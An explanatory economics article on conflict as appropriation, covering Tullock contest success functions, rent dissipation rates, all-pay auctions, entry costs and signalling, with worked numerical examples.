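# Conflict as appropriation: contest theory, rent dissipation and the line between wasteful conflict and market competition

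## What does it mean to define conflict as taking rather than making?

In economics, conflict means spending resources to take what other people hold or would otherwise get, or to stop others from doing so. Economists who study it call this appropriation and distinguish it from production, which creates goods or services. They treat raiding, guarding, arming, suing and lobbying as ordinary ways of making a living, which use time and money that could otherwise go to farming or manufacturing.

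To see why the distinction matters, suppose two farmers each have ten hours a day, and an hour in the field yields one sack of grain. If both farm all day, they harvest twenty sacks. If each instead spends five hours raiding the other's barn and guarding his own, they harvest ten, and if they are equally good at raiding and guarding, each ends the day with five. Raiding can move grain between barns and guarding can keep it in place, but neither produces any, so the farmers lose the ten sacks they would have grown in those hours.

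Neither farmer can safely stop on his own. If one farms full time while the other still spends five hours raiding, the harvest rises to fifteen sacks, but the farmer who grew ten of them has left his barn unguarded.

More generally, the amount of conflict among a group of agents is the share of their resources that they spend on appropriation. If R is an agent's resources and F is its fighting effort (which many papers call "guns", G), the appropriation share is total F divided by total R. For the farmers, it is ten hours out of twenty, or one half.

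*The analytics of continuing conflict* (Hirshleifer, 1988) explicitly defines appropriation to include both seizing what others control and defending against such seizures. Including defence does not imply that the victim is to blame. The economics of theft explains why it is included. Stealing ten dollars only transfers the money, without using up any value. But as the online economics library Econlib explains, profitable stealing draws workers away from washing dishes and waiting on tables, and it leads victims to buy locks, alarms and guard dogs. The thief's working day and the victim's lock both use up resources, and the lock would have no use in a world without thieves.

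Conflict under this definition doesn't require a fight. If both farmers guard their fields so well that neither ever raids, the hours they spend on watch still grow no grain. *Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), makes the same point about states, which may arm and never go to war because arms also help them deter rivals and bargain. Hirshleifer described his 1988 model as one with "coercive taking but no actual battle" (quoted in *The Costs of Conflict*). A cold war would score zero on a count of casualties but may score very high on the appropriation share. Because the share measures only effort, burnt fields and dead soldiers have to be counted separately. Garfinkel and Skaperdas treat such destruction as a further loss that gives armed rivals a reason to settle.

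### Contests, and two ways of measuring them

The farmers fight over grain that they must also grow, but in a simpler case, the prize is fixed in advance. A contest is a game in which rivals spend effort, which they cannot recover, to raise their chance of winning a prize or their share of it. Suppose two firms (n = 2) want the same import licence, worth V = 100. The first spends x₁ = 30 on lobbyists and the second spends x₂ = 10. One firm gets the licence, and the loser does not get its money back.

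The rule that turns efforts into chances is the contest success function. The most common version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock brought into the study of lobbying:

p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

With m = 1, the first firm's chance of winning is 30/40, or 75 percent. If the prize is divisible, the 75 percent can instead be the firm's share of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a contestant who cares only about the average payoff has no reason to prefer the chance or the share.

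The exponent m, which some authors write as r or R, is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. The same three-to-one lead gives the first firm a 63 percent chance at m = 0.5, 90 percent at m = 2 and about 96 percent at m = 3. When m is low, luck matters a lot. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and no contestant gets its effort back.

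Economists usually predict how much the firms will spend by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only his own choice. Spending of 30 and 10 is not an equilibrium. The second firm has a quarter chance at the licence, so it expects to win 25 and, after spending 10, to gain 15. If it raised its spending to 25, it would expect to gain about 20.5. When m = 1, the equilibrium is for each firm to spend 25. Each then has an even chance and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25, and a firm that moved to 20 or 30 would expect slightly less.

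In the ratio form, zero spending by both firms can never be an equilibrium. If both spend nothing, each has an equal chance of getting the licence, but a firm that then spends a single cent wins for certain. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called this a crucial flaw, because two-sided peace and one-sided surrender both happen. He proposed a formula in which the chances depend on the difference between the efforts. In his numerical example, again with a prize of 100, the first unit of effort raises a contestant's chance from 50 percent to just under 51. That gain is worth slightly less than the unit costs, so both sides stay disarmed. When a ratio-form model predicts that rivals will always arm, the prediction therefore comes partly from the formula, not from self-interest alone. Data had not settled which formula is right when Garfinkel and Skaperdas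 wrote their survey, as they knew of no empirical estimate of any contest success function for conflict.

The licence is worth lobbying for because it carries a rent, a gain above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a trader would import a sack of goods for a margin of 10, and the shortage created by licensing raises that margin to 25, the extra 15 is rent because he would stay in the trade without it.

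Two measures of waste are easy to confuse. The dissipation rate, D, is the total effort spent on winning a prize divided by the prize's value. The two firms each spend 25 to win a prize worth 100, so D is 50 percent. The appropriation share is the same total effort divided by the two firms' combined resources. If those resources come to 1,000, the appropriation share is 5 percent. A high D means that rivals together spend most of the prize's value trying to win it, which can happen even when the prize is very small and the economy very peaceful.

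India in the 1960s shows how far D and the appropriation share can differ. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Krueger estimated that Indian government controls created rents of 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, of which 10.3 billion came from import licences. The figures are rough because she valued the licences at 75 percent of the value of imports, relying on a government committee's statement that they were worth at least their face value. In her model, workers leave farming to seek licences until doing so pays no better, on average, than farming. The labour they have used is then worth as much as the rents, so D is 100 percent. National income was 201 billion rupees, so the same effort comes to about 7.3 percent of it, which is roughly the appropriation share if income stands in for resources. Both percentages assume that competition for the licences was as free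 as in the model. The economist David Henderson notes that Krueger did not try to estimate what fraction of the rents people actually used up.

The dissipation rate is hard to apply to the two farmers. Their prize is the harvest, and every hour of raiding shrinks it, so there is no fixed V to divide by. The appropriation share therefore serves as the general definition.

### Where the idea came from

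Economists distinguished producing goods from taking them long before they modelled both. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) begins with two founders of mathematical economics, Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested people act either with or without the consent of those they affect, and he called the first contract and the second war. In 1906, Pareto divided human effort into producing or transforming goods and the "appropriation of goods produced by others". The economists who built on their work kept contract in their models but left out war.

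Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian better known for his statistics, formally modeled the choice between producing and taking in a 1954 book on why some regions of the world grow rich and others do not. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first to do so, but they say the book had no discernible influence on economics. The University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, a page on his work, credits the book with anticipating the later study of rent seeking.

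The line of work that did catch on began with a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises the price, some buyers drop out. Textbooks counted those lost sales as the social cost and treated the extra money that the remaining buyers paid as a transfer to the monopolist. When economists measured the lost sales in the United States, they came to only 0.07 percent of national product in one study and 0.01 percent in another. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls his 1967 answer. A firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals disappeared would spend $99 to get rid of them. Proper accounts would then show a profit of $1, and an investigator would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered. The 1967 article also covered theft, because thief and victim both spend resources to influence the outcome.

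Three journals rejected Tullock's article, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that everybody already knew it. One referee wanted the part about theft removed, but the journal that eventually published the article added "Theft" to the title. Krueger made essentially the same argument seven years later without citing Tullock, who assumes she had never seen his paper, and the subject took its name from her term "rent seeking". The $99 in Tullock's example is close to the most a firm would pay, which leaves open how much rivals spend when several of them compete for the same prize. Much of the mathematical work that followed was on that question.

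That work took the prize as given. Hirshleifer objected in 1989 that it therefore ignored what the lobbyists and litigants could have produced instead, which his 1988 model had already taken into account. In that model, agents divide their resources between production and appropriation in whatever way benefits them most, and the amount there is to fight over depends on how they divide them. In *Theorizing about conflict* (1995), he described exchange and conflict as "coequal branches" of economics, which was roughly Edgeworth's starting point.

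### The trouble with competition

This vocabulary also describes ordinary business rivalry uncomfortably well. A baker who gets up at three to make better bread is trying to win customers who would otherwise go to the shop across the road, and she cannot recover the lost sleep if they stay away. The ratio form would describe her chances as well as it describes a lobbyist's, and economists use that family of formulas for advertising and sport. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, starts from a foot race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent. In both cases he spends effort to raise his chance of the prize, and x, V and m look the same.

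Looking at an activity is not always enough to tell whether it is taking or making. Building a factory normally counts as production, but Krueger found that where governments handed out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, a sensible owner might build plant he had no use for to qualify for more licences. Conversely, Tullock (2005), in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, considered soap manufacturers whose advertising largely cancels out, and declined to call it rent seeking. He wanted a way to weigh the costs of competition against its gains, but could not determine even whether hotel guests would prefer free toothpaste or a slightly smaller bill.

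To distinguish market competition from conflict, Skaperdas and Vaidya look at what the effort does for third parties. For a baker, these are the people who eat her bread. But they also eat bread from the rival shop, and she gets up at three to beat that shop. This leaves open how her effort differs from a lobbyist's.

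## How much of the prize is spent in a Tullock contest?

The baker and the lobbyist affect third parties differently, but each has to decide how much effort to make, and the same model covers both decisions. Tullock developed the model in a 1980 paper, after finding what Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, call a paradox in the competition for rents. The simplest version is a lottery. In *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), Alan and Bob buy tickets for the same prize. Each ticket Bob buys makes Alan's tickets worth less, so the number Alan should buy depends on how many he expects Bob to buy.

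In general, n identical contestants each choose an effort x, measured by what it costs them. Under the ratio form, contestant i expects to gain

V · xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ) − xᵢ

He should keep adding effort until one more unit raises his expected winnings by exactly the 1 that it costs. Taking the derivative gives this condition:

V · m · xᵢᵐ⁻¹ · (sum of the others' xᵐ) / (sum of everyone's xᵐ)² = 1

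Since the contestants are identical, look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same x. The others' sum is then (n − 1)xᵐ and the full sum is nxᵐ. Nearly all the powers of x cancel, which leaves

m(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, and so x = m(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending, and dividing that by V gives the dissipation rate:

D = m(n − 1) / n

For the two firms that want the import licence (V = 100, m = 1), the formula again gives 25 each and a D of 50 percent. With ten contestants, each spends only 9, but the total is 90, so D is 90 percent. Each pays 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is 1.

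The formula describes an equilibrium only if m is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. If m is larger, each contestant's expected gain, V/n − x, is negative, so a contestant would do better to spend nothing.

### When the formula gives more than the prize

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and m = 3. According to the formula, each spends 75, for a total of 150. Tullock gave this apparent overspending a lot of attention because it implied so much waste. But each contestant would spend 75 for an even chance at 100, an average loss of 25. If one drops out, the other can win with a tiny outlay, and then the first wants to come back in, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable.

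Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that when m (their R) is above 2, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each contestant chooses among several effort levels at random, with set probabilities. They also proved that average total spending cannot exceed the prize, V. Either contestant can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so neither has a negative average gain in equilibrium. Somebody always gets the prize, so the two average gains add up to V minus average total spending. Since that sum cannot be negative, average total spending is at most V.

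In one of their examples, the prize is worth 3 units, m is 3, and the two contestants can only spend whole units. Each spends 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend about 2.57 units on average, or 86 percent of the prize. Although this average is below the value of the prize, they overspend in about 18 percent of contests, when both spend 2 and the total is 4 units. When the prize is worth 80 of the smallest units contestants can spend, D is between 97.5 and 100 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the units shrink toward zero.

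A result collected in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) extends this to any number of contestants, n. The expected gain is zero once m reaches n/(n − 1). If everyone follows the same strategy, D is therefore the smaller of m(n − 1)/n and 100 percent.

| Decisiveness | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| m = 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
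| m = 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| m = 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

D stays at 100 percent as m rises towards the all-pay auction. This need not hold for other success functions. In the cubic model of *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), dissipation is highest at an intermediate strength of competition and falls once contestants start to randomise.

### Cheaper effort

So far x has been an amount of money. Suppose instead that the firms buy hours of lobbying at a price of c per hour. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives the equilibrium, in which each firm buys m(n − 1)V/(n²c) hours. If c halves, each firm buys twice as many hours, so its total spending stays at m(n − 1)V/n².

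With V = 100, m = 1 and two firms, each firm buys 25 hours of lobbying when an hour costs 1. If the price falls to 0.50, each firm doubles its lobbying to 50 hours and still spends 25. Each still has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 25.

The ratio form depends only on proportions, so if both firms double their hours, neither firm's chance of winning changes. Measured in money, they are therefore playing the same game before and after the price cut. This result requires the ratio form, a fixed prize and number of contestants, and a price that falls by the same proportion for everyone.

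If only one firm gets the discount, total spending changes. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, solve the case of two contestants with m = 1, where a unit of money buys a₁ units of effort for one and a₂ for the other:

D = 2a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)²

D, the share of the prize spent, is 50 percent when the two firms have equal costs and lower when their costs differ. Suppose the prize is 100 and the cost of effort halves for the first firm only. Each firm then spends about 22, so D falls to 44 percent. The first firm now wins two times in three, and its expected gain rises from 25 to 44, while its rival's falls to 11. If the rival later gets the same discount, total spending returns to 50 and each firm's expected gain to 25. A cost cut for the firm with lower costs therefore reduces total spending, while a cut for the other firm increases it until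 their costs are equal.

### Unequal rivals

Contestants can also value the prize differently. Suppose it is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, with m = 1. By Corchón's formulas, the first spends 64 and the second 16, and the first wins 80 percent of the time. Their expected gains are 256 and 4, or 260 in total. A free coin toss would give them expected gains of 200 and 50, or 250 in total. The contest does better, even though the contestants spend 80 on it, because the prize goes more often to the one who values it more. Giving the prize directly to the first contestant would be better than either, but that requires knowing which contestant values it more.

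When a contest has many unequal contestants, some stay out altogether. In Bitcoin mining, for example, miners' computers compete to add the next block of transactions, and a miner's chance of the reward is proportional to its share of the computing power, which makes this a Tullock contest with m = 1. *Tullock Contests in the Wild* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2025) reports a result by Arnosti and Weinberg that a miner whose cost per machine is c gets a share of 1 − c/c*, where c* is a threshold cost, or nothing if its cost is above the threshold. The total number of machines is the prize divided by c*, as *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (2025) also derives.

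The dissipation rate, D, is the miners' total spending on machines as a fraction of the rewards, and it equals 1 minus the sum of their squared shares of the rewards. In Garimidi and colleagues' example, the miners' costs per machine are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on without end. Only the first seven take part, and the one with the lowest cost gets about 43 percent of the rewards. D is 72 percent, and the rest of the prize isn't spent even though the number of potential rivals is unlimited, because none of them can match the leaders' costs.

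### Free entry

Economists often argued that if anyone can enter a contest, the contestants will together spend the full value of the prize. Cornes and Hartley recount that Tullock thought this explained too much, since people sometimes seem to spend far less. One reason, according to his formula, is that with m = 1, D gets close to 100 percent only when n is large, and something may keep n small.

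That something is often the cost of entry. With m = 1, each contestant gains V/n² from the contest itself, so people enter until V/n² falls to the entry cost. If V = 100 and entry costs 1, ten people enter, and they spend 90 on the contest and 10 on entry. If entry costs 4, only five enter, and they spend 80 on the contest and 20 on entry. In both cases the total equals the prize. When the numbers don't divide evenly, a little is left over. An entry cost of 10, for example, brings in three contestants, who spend about 97 in all. A small D may therefore mean only that contestants have spent the rest of the prize on entry.

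Diminishing returns make little difference to this result. With m = 0.5, D cannot exceed 50 percent, however many contestants there are, but the prize attracts more of them. If the prize is 100 and entry costs 1, fifty people enter, and they spend 49 on the contest and 50 on entry. Cornes and Hartley prove that, under diminishing returns, contest spending and entry costs together use up nearly all of the prize whenever entry costs are small enough.

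The entry cost may also be income that a contestant gives up. In Corchón's version of the choice that Krueger studied, people can enter the contest or do productive work. Five people choose the contest when productive work pays 4, and ten do when it pays 1.

Entry also matters when effort becomes cheaper. Thum (2018), in *The Economic Cost of Bitcoin Mining*, writes that extra computing and new competitors completely offset any fall in energy costs. In his equations, however, the number of miners depends on the reward and the fixed cost of setting up, so cheaper electricity leads to more computing but not more miners. A lower set-up cost brings in more miners. In the example above, cutting the entry cost from 4 to 1 raises contest spending from 80 to 90, but total spending, including entry costs, stays at 100.

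Thum assumed that, with free entry, mining costs as much as the coins it produces are worth, and so put the total cost up to the end of 2017 at about 5.3 billion dollars. He did not add up what miners paid. If some miners have cheaper power than any newcomer can find, they keep part of the reward as profit and his method overstates the cost.

If entry is free, the gain reaches zero when n = m/(m − 1), which is three contestants at m = 1.5. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, point out that this reasoning only makes sense for m between 1 and 2. Even in that range, contestants may spend less than the full prize. If two firms are already spending 37.5 each at m = 1.5, no amount of spending would be profitable for a third, so the contest can settle there, with D at 75 percent.

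### Rising costs

Many kinds of effort get harder as one does more of them. The tenth hour of work in a day is usually harder than the first. Frankel and Kartik (2026) note in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* that if effort x costs xᵞ, with γ above 1, and the chance of winning is proportional to effort, D is (1/γ)(n − 1)/n. This is the basic formula with m = 1/γ. If costs rise with the square of effort, ten contestants spend 45 percent of the prize, compared with 90 percent when costs are proportional to effort.

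How far this protects the prize in a large contest depends on how much the first penny of spending achieves, which would be very hard to observe. The first penny matters because each contestant spends very little when there are many. If a contestant's weight in the contest is x⁰·⁵, the first penny has a very large effect for its size, and D levels off at 50 percent. Cornes and Hartley change the weight to (x + k)⁰·⁵ − k⁰·⁵. For any k above zero, however small, the first penny achieves less, and D approaches 100 percent as the number of contestants grows.

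### The difference form

All of this uses the ratio form. In Hirshleifer's alternative, only the gap between the two efforts matters:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k sets how much a given lead in effort affects the chance of winning. An extra unit of effort helps most when the two sides are making equal effort, which Hirshleifer thought was true of armies. He expected the ratio form to suit fights on an open, uniform battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit fights in which the loser has somewhere to hide and the winner gets tired.

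A fall in the price of effort leaves total spending unchanged in the ratio form, but it can start a fight in the difference form. When neither rival is armed, the first unit of effort is worth about kV/4. In Hirshleifer's example of two rivals who stay disarmed, k is 0.04 and V is 100, so that unit is worth no more than the 1 it costs. If the price halves for both of them, arming pays. At any level of effort they might share, each would want to add another unit, until the total cost is so high that giving up is better, and the equilibrium involves random choices.

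One side may also spend nothing. Hirshleifer considers the contestants who value the prize at 400 and 100, with k still at 0.04. The first spends about 66, close to the 64 it would spend under the ratio form. The second spends nothing and still has a 7 percent chance of winning.

Corchón objects that difference forms make the chances of winning depend on the units. Someone who counts spending in cents instead of dollars gets different odds unless he also rescales k. Skaperdas proved in 1996 that only the ratio form meets a list of conditions, one of which is that the units don't matter. But Corchón doubts another condition on the list, that removing one contestant leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In his example of a three-team league, teams 1 and 2 each win the title half the time and team 3 never does. Without team 3, team 1 always wins, because team 2 got most of its points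 by beating team 3. Neither form is right for every contest, so predicting the effect of cheaper effort requires some evidence about which form applies.

### Contests with several battles

Some contests are fought as a sequence of battles, such as a lawsuit that goes through several courts or a race for a party's nomination with many primaries. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests of this kind between two players for one prize.

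In a best-of-three match for a prize of 100, with m = 1 in each battle, a third battle is the same as the basic contest, so each player spends 25 and expects to gain 25. In the second battle, the leader gets 100 if he wins and a position worth 25 if he loses, so he has 75 at stake, while his opponent has only 25. They spend about 14 and 5, and the leader wins that battle three times in four. In the opening battle, each spends about 16. Over the whole match they spend 64 percent of the prize on average. That is more than the 50 percent spent in a single battle, but the player who loses the opening battle nearly gives up, which lets the other ease off too. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

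Deng and colleagues prove that D, the share of the prize spent, stays below a fixed level under 100 percent in best-of-K matches and in a tug-of-war, where a player must get a certain number of wins ahead. This holds no matter how long the contest is. The order of past wins doesn't matter in these contests, so an early win keeps its value to the end.

If a player instead has to win K battles in a row, one loss wipes out a lead, so the player who is behind keeps trying, and D approaches 100 percent as K grows. Deng and colleagues prove that, in general, D approaches 100 percent if and only if each player will almost certainly be in a nearly hopeless position at some point before the contest ends, a condition they call transient dominance. Such a position is worth almost nothing, and a player spends effort on every battle before reaching it, so his prospects at the start can't be worth much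 more. The same is true of his opponent, so nearly all of the prize must go on effort.

They suggest that markets with repeated technological upheavals are like this, and give the illustration of Nokia, whose lead in older mobile phones did not carry over to smartphones. They do not estimate D for any industry, but the example suggests that the basic two-firm contest could badly understate spending in a rivalry where leads do not last.

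### Effort that reveals ability

In a Tullock contest, more effort gives a contestant a better chance of winning. People also use effort to show qualities that others cannot see, which economists call signalling. A degree can help someone get a job even if she learned nothing, as long as less able people would have found the degree harder to earn.

Frankel and Kartik calculate how much of the benefit from signalling its cost uses up. Let β be the percentage by which the reward rises when others think a person 1 percent more able, and let σ be the percentage by which the cost of a signal falls when she really is 1 percent more able. If both are constant, the share wasted is

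β / (β + σ)

In the usual textbook example both are 1, so half the benefit is lost. Making the exam harder doesn't change this share, provided it multiplies the effort per unit by the same factor for everyone. Candidates do less, but each unit takes more effort, and their total effort must still be enough to deter less able people from copying them.

Frankel and Kartik then let n candidates compete for a single job that goes to whoever seems most able. If abilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum and σ = 1, the waste is (n − 1)/n, exactly as in a Tullock contest with m = 1. But if the cost of effort rises with its square, ten contestants waste 45 percent in the Tullock contest and 90 percent in the signalling one. An employer could therefore reduce waste by making each further step more costly in the Tullock contest, but not in the signalling one. Offering more jobs, inviting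 fewer candidates or using a test that able people find much easier than others do would help. With σ = 3, the waste for ten candidates falls to 75 percent.

The benefit of the information that signalling provides can also outweigh the waste. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they believe to be able. When β and σ are both 2, signalling uses up half of the benefit, but workers are still better off on average than if employers treated them all alike, provided the standard deviation of ability exceeds its mean.

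## When is the whole prize lost?

In an all-pay auction, the limit of the Tullock contest as m grows, both firms pay and the one that spends more on lobbying always gets the import licence, even if it leads by only one cent. No pair of fixed bids can therefore be an equilibrium. If one firm bids 30 and the other 40, the first loses its 30 and would do better to bid nothing, but then the other could win with one cent instead of 40. If both bid 40, either can turn an even chance into a certain win by adding a cent. If both bid nothing, either can win by bidding a cent. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, go through the same cases for any number of bidders and conclude that the bidders must bid at random.

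### Two equal bidders

Let F(x) be the probability that the rival bids x or less. A firm that bids x wins with that probability, so it expects to gain

V · F(x) − x

A firm is only willing to choose at random among several bids if they all have the same expected gain. A bid close to zero costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so its expected gain is about zero. Every other bid the firm uses must then have an expected gain of zero too, which means that

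F(x) = x / V

With V = 100, each firm picks a bid between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 30 beats the rival 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. A bid of 80 brings in 80 on average and costs 80. Bids above 100 lose money for certain. Since no bid does better than break even, neither firm can gain by bidding differently.

Each firm bids 50 on average, so together they spend 100, the full value of the licence. In the Tullock contest with m = 1, the same two firms spend 50 in total.

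A firm with n − 1 equal rivals must outbid all of them to win, and F(x) becomes (x/V) to the power 1/(n − 1). The average bid is V/n, so total spending is again V on average. With ten firms the average bid is 10, but half of all bids are below about 0.20, because most firms bid very little and a few bid a great deal.

Hillman and Samet used this result to defend estimates like Krueger's, which treat the value of a rent as the amount people waste pursuing it. Those estimates assumed open competition, and critics could object that connections and inside knowledge keep most people out. But in an all-pay auction, two equal bidders are enough to use up the whole prize.

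They also found two exceptions. Bidders spend less than the prize if they dislike risk or face a minimum bid. If the official ignores bids below 20, each of two firms stays out one time in five, and their average combined spending falls to 96. Both stay out in 4 percent of contests, and in Hillman and Samet's model nobody then gets the licence.

### Average and actual spending

The firms spend 100 on average, but in any one contest their bids can add up to anything from almost 0 to almost 200. The total exceeds 100 half the time and 150 one time in eight. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999) calculate in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that the chance of spending more than the prize falls from 50 percent with two bidders to 44 percent with very many. The average stays at 100, so with many bidders the contests that exceed the prize do so by more, on average, than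 the others fall short.

A single contest therefore reveals little about how wasteful a kind of contest is. Two firms can spend a combined 160 on a prize of 100 without having made a mistake, and the same strategy can lead another two to spend only 40. Interviewing only licence holders would also mislead, because it would make lobbying look very profitable. The higher bid averages 67 and the lower 33, so the winner makes an average profit of 33 and the loser loses the same amount.

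The war of attrition is closely related to the all-pay auction. Rivals keep paying until one gives up, so the winner pays only as much as the last rival to leave. Hillman and Samet note that equal rivals again spend, in total, the value of the prize on average. But one contestant may spend more than the prize is worth, which never happens in the all-pay auction.

### Unequal bidders

Now suppose the licence is worth 100 to the first firm and 50 to the second. The second firm never bids more than 50, so the first has no need to either. Che and Gale derive the equilibrium for such cases in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. The first firm picks a bid at random between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The second firm stays out half the time and otherwise picks its bid in the same way.

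If the first firm bids 20, it wins whenever the second stays out or bids less than 20, which happens 70 percent of the time. Its expected gain is 70 − 20 = 50, and any other bid up to 50 gives the same expected gain. If the second firm bids 20, it wins 40 percent of the time, and its expected gain is 20 − 20 = 0. On average the first firm spends 25 and the second 12.5, for a total of 37.5. The second firm wins half of the contests it enters, or a quarter of all contests.

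Society loses the effort of 37.5, provided that it uses up resources and isn't a payment to a seller. It also loses an average of 12.5 through misallocation, because in a quarter of contests the licence goes to the firm that values it 50 less than its rival does. The two losses add up to 50, which is what the licence is worth to the second firm. For any pair of values, the total loss equals the lower one, because the stronger bidder expects to gain the difference between the two values and the weaker bidder expects to gain nothing.

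The table compares the all-pay auction with the Tullock contest at m = 1. The prize is always worth 100 to the stronger firm.

| Value to weaker firm | All-pay: effort | All-pay: misallocation | All-pay: total loss | Tullock: effort | Tullock: misallocation | Tullock: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 65.6 | 9.4 | 75 | 42.9 | 10.7 | 53.6 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
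| 25 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Between equal firms, the all-pay auction wastes twice as much as the Tullock contest. When the prize is worth four times as much to one firm as to the other, the all-pay auction wastes less than the Tullock contest, because the weaker firm usually stays out and the stronger one can bid low. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) use this effect to explain why some political prizes attract few lobbying groups and little spending relative to their value.

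Limiting how much each firm may bid can increase the waste. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 50 to the other, and the official sets a maximum bid of 24. By bidding 24, the weaker firm can get at least an even chance of winning a prize worth 50 to it, so it always bids the maximum, and so does its rival. Total spending rises from 37.5 to 48. The weaker firm also wins half the time instead of a quarter, which doubles the loss from misallocation to 25. Only a limit below 18.75 would reduce spending. Che and Gale note that spending on US congressional races doubled after a federal law limited campaign contributions, but they don't treat this as proof, since other things changed at the same time and donors had ways around the limits.

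### Three or more bidders

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) showed in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that three or more equal bidders have infinitely many equilibria. Hillman and Samet had thought there were only a few, in which some bidders stay out and the rest all use the same strategy. In one of the equilibria for three bidders and a prize of 100, the third bids nothing half the time and otherwise bids more than 25. The other two bid more aggressively below 25 than they would if all three used the same strategy, which makes small bids unprofitable for the third. In every equilibrium, each bidder's expected gain is zero and total spending averages 100.

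With one strong bidder and several equal weaker ones, average total spending depends on which equilibrium the bidders play. If three bidders value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, they spend an average of 37.5 in total when one of the weaker bidders always stays out, and about 36.2 when the two weaker bidders use the same strategy. If all three values differ, there is only one equilibrium, and the bidder with the lowest value never bids.

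Baye and colleagues apply this to monopoly, the problem that started the study of rent seeking. Several producers lobby a regulator for the right to be a monopolist, and a consumer group lobbies for low prices. Suppose the monopoly would earn 80 and its high price would also destroy 40 worth of sales. Winning is then worth 80 to a producer and 120 to the consumers. If all lobbying is wasteful, the average social cost, including the sales lost whenever a producer wins, is exactly 80, regardless of how many producers lobby or which equilibrium they play. The monopoly profit therefore equals the full average cost, even though the consumers sometimes win.

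### Private information

So far each firm has known what the licence is worth to its rival, but often a firm knows only its own value. Suppose each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Firms no longer need to randomize their bids in equilibrium, because a firm that doesn't know its rival's value can't predict the rival's bid. A firm with value v bids v²/200. If the licence is worth 60 to it, it bids 18, wins 60 percent of the time and has an expected net gain of 18.

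Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, calculates that the firms spend 33.3 in total on average. The licence always goes to the firm that values it more and is worth 66.7 to that firm on average, so together the firms keep half of its value.

When both firms know the values and one becomes slightly stronger, the weaker firm bids less and total spending falls. Private information can reverse this. In Kirkegaard's model, both firms spend more on average when the top of one firm's range rises a little above 100 while the other's stays at 100. The weaker firm may still have the higher value, so it bids more to keep up when its value is high. With evenly spread values, total spending keeps rising until one firm's range is about twelve times as wide as the other's.

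Even a little uncertainty is enough to reverse the effect of a small inequality. Kirkegaard's proof requires every value down to zero to be possible for each firm, but low values can be arbitrarily unlikely. If each firm almost certainly values the licence at close to 100, equal firms still spend nearly 100 in total. But making one slightly stronger raises spending, whereas it would lower spending if both values were known.

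### Search contests

In some contests, spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score. For example, a firm that builds prototypes for a design competition pays for each one without knowing how good it will be. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models N players who pay c for each attempt, see how good the result is, and decide whether to submit it or try again. The best submission wins a fixed prize W.

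Suppose that there is no limit on attempts and that everyone submits the first design above some quality threshold. A design exactly at the threshold is certain to lose, since every rival's submission will be better. It is therefore worth nothing, and because a player at the threshold is indifferent between submitting and trying again, trying again must be worth nothing too. One more attempt produces an acceptable design with probability p, and an acceptable design wins one time in N. The cost of the attempt must equal this expected benefit:

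c = p · W / N, and so p = Nc / W

With two firms, a prize of 100 and a cost of 5 per prototype, the chance p that a prototype meets a firm's threshold is 10 percent. Each firm builds ten prototypes on average and spends 50. With five firms, p is 25 percent, and each firm builds four on average and spends 20. Total spending averages 100 in both cases, regardless of how likely a good design is. Unlike in the all-pay auction, the firms never choose at random. If a prototype costs half as much, each firm raises its threshold and builds twice as many, so total spending stays the same but the winning design tends to be better.

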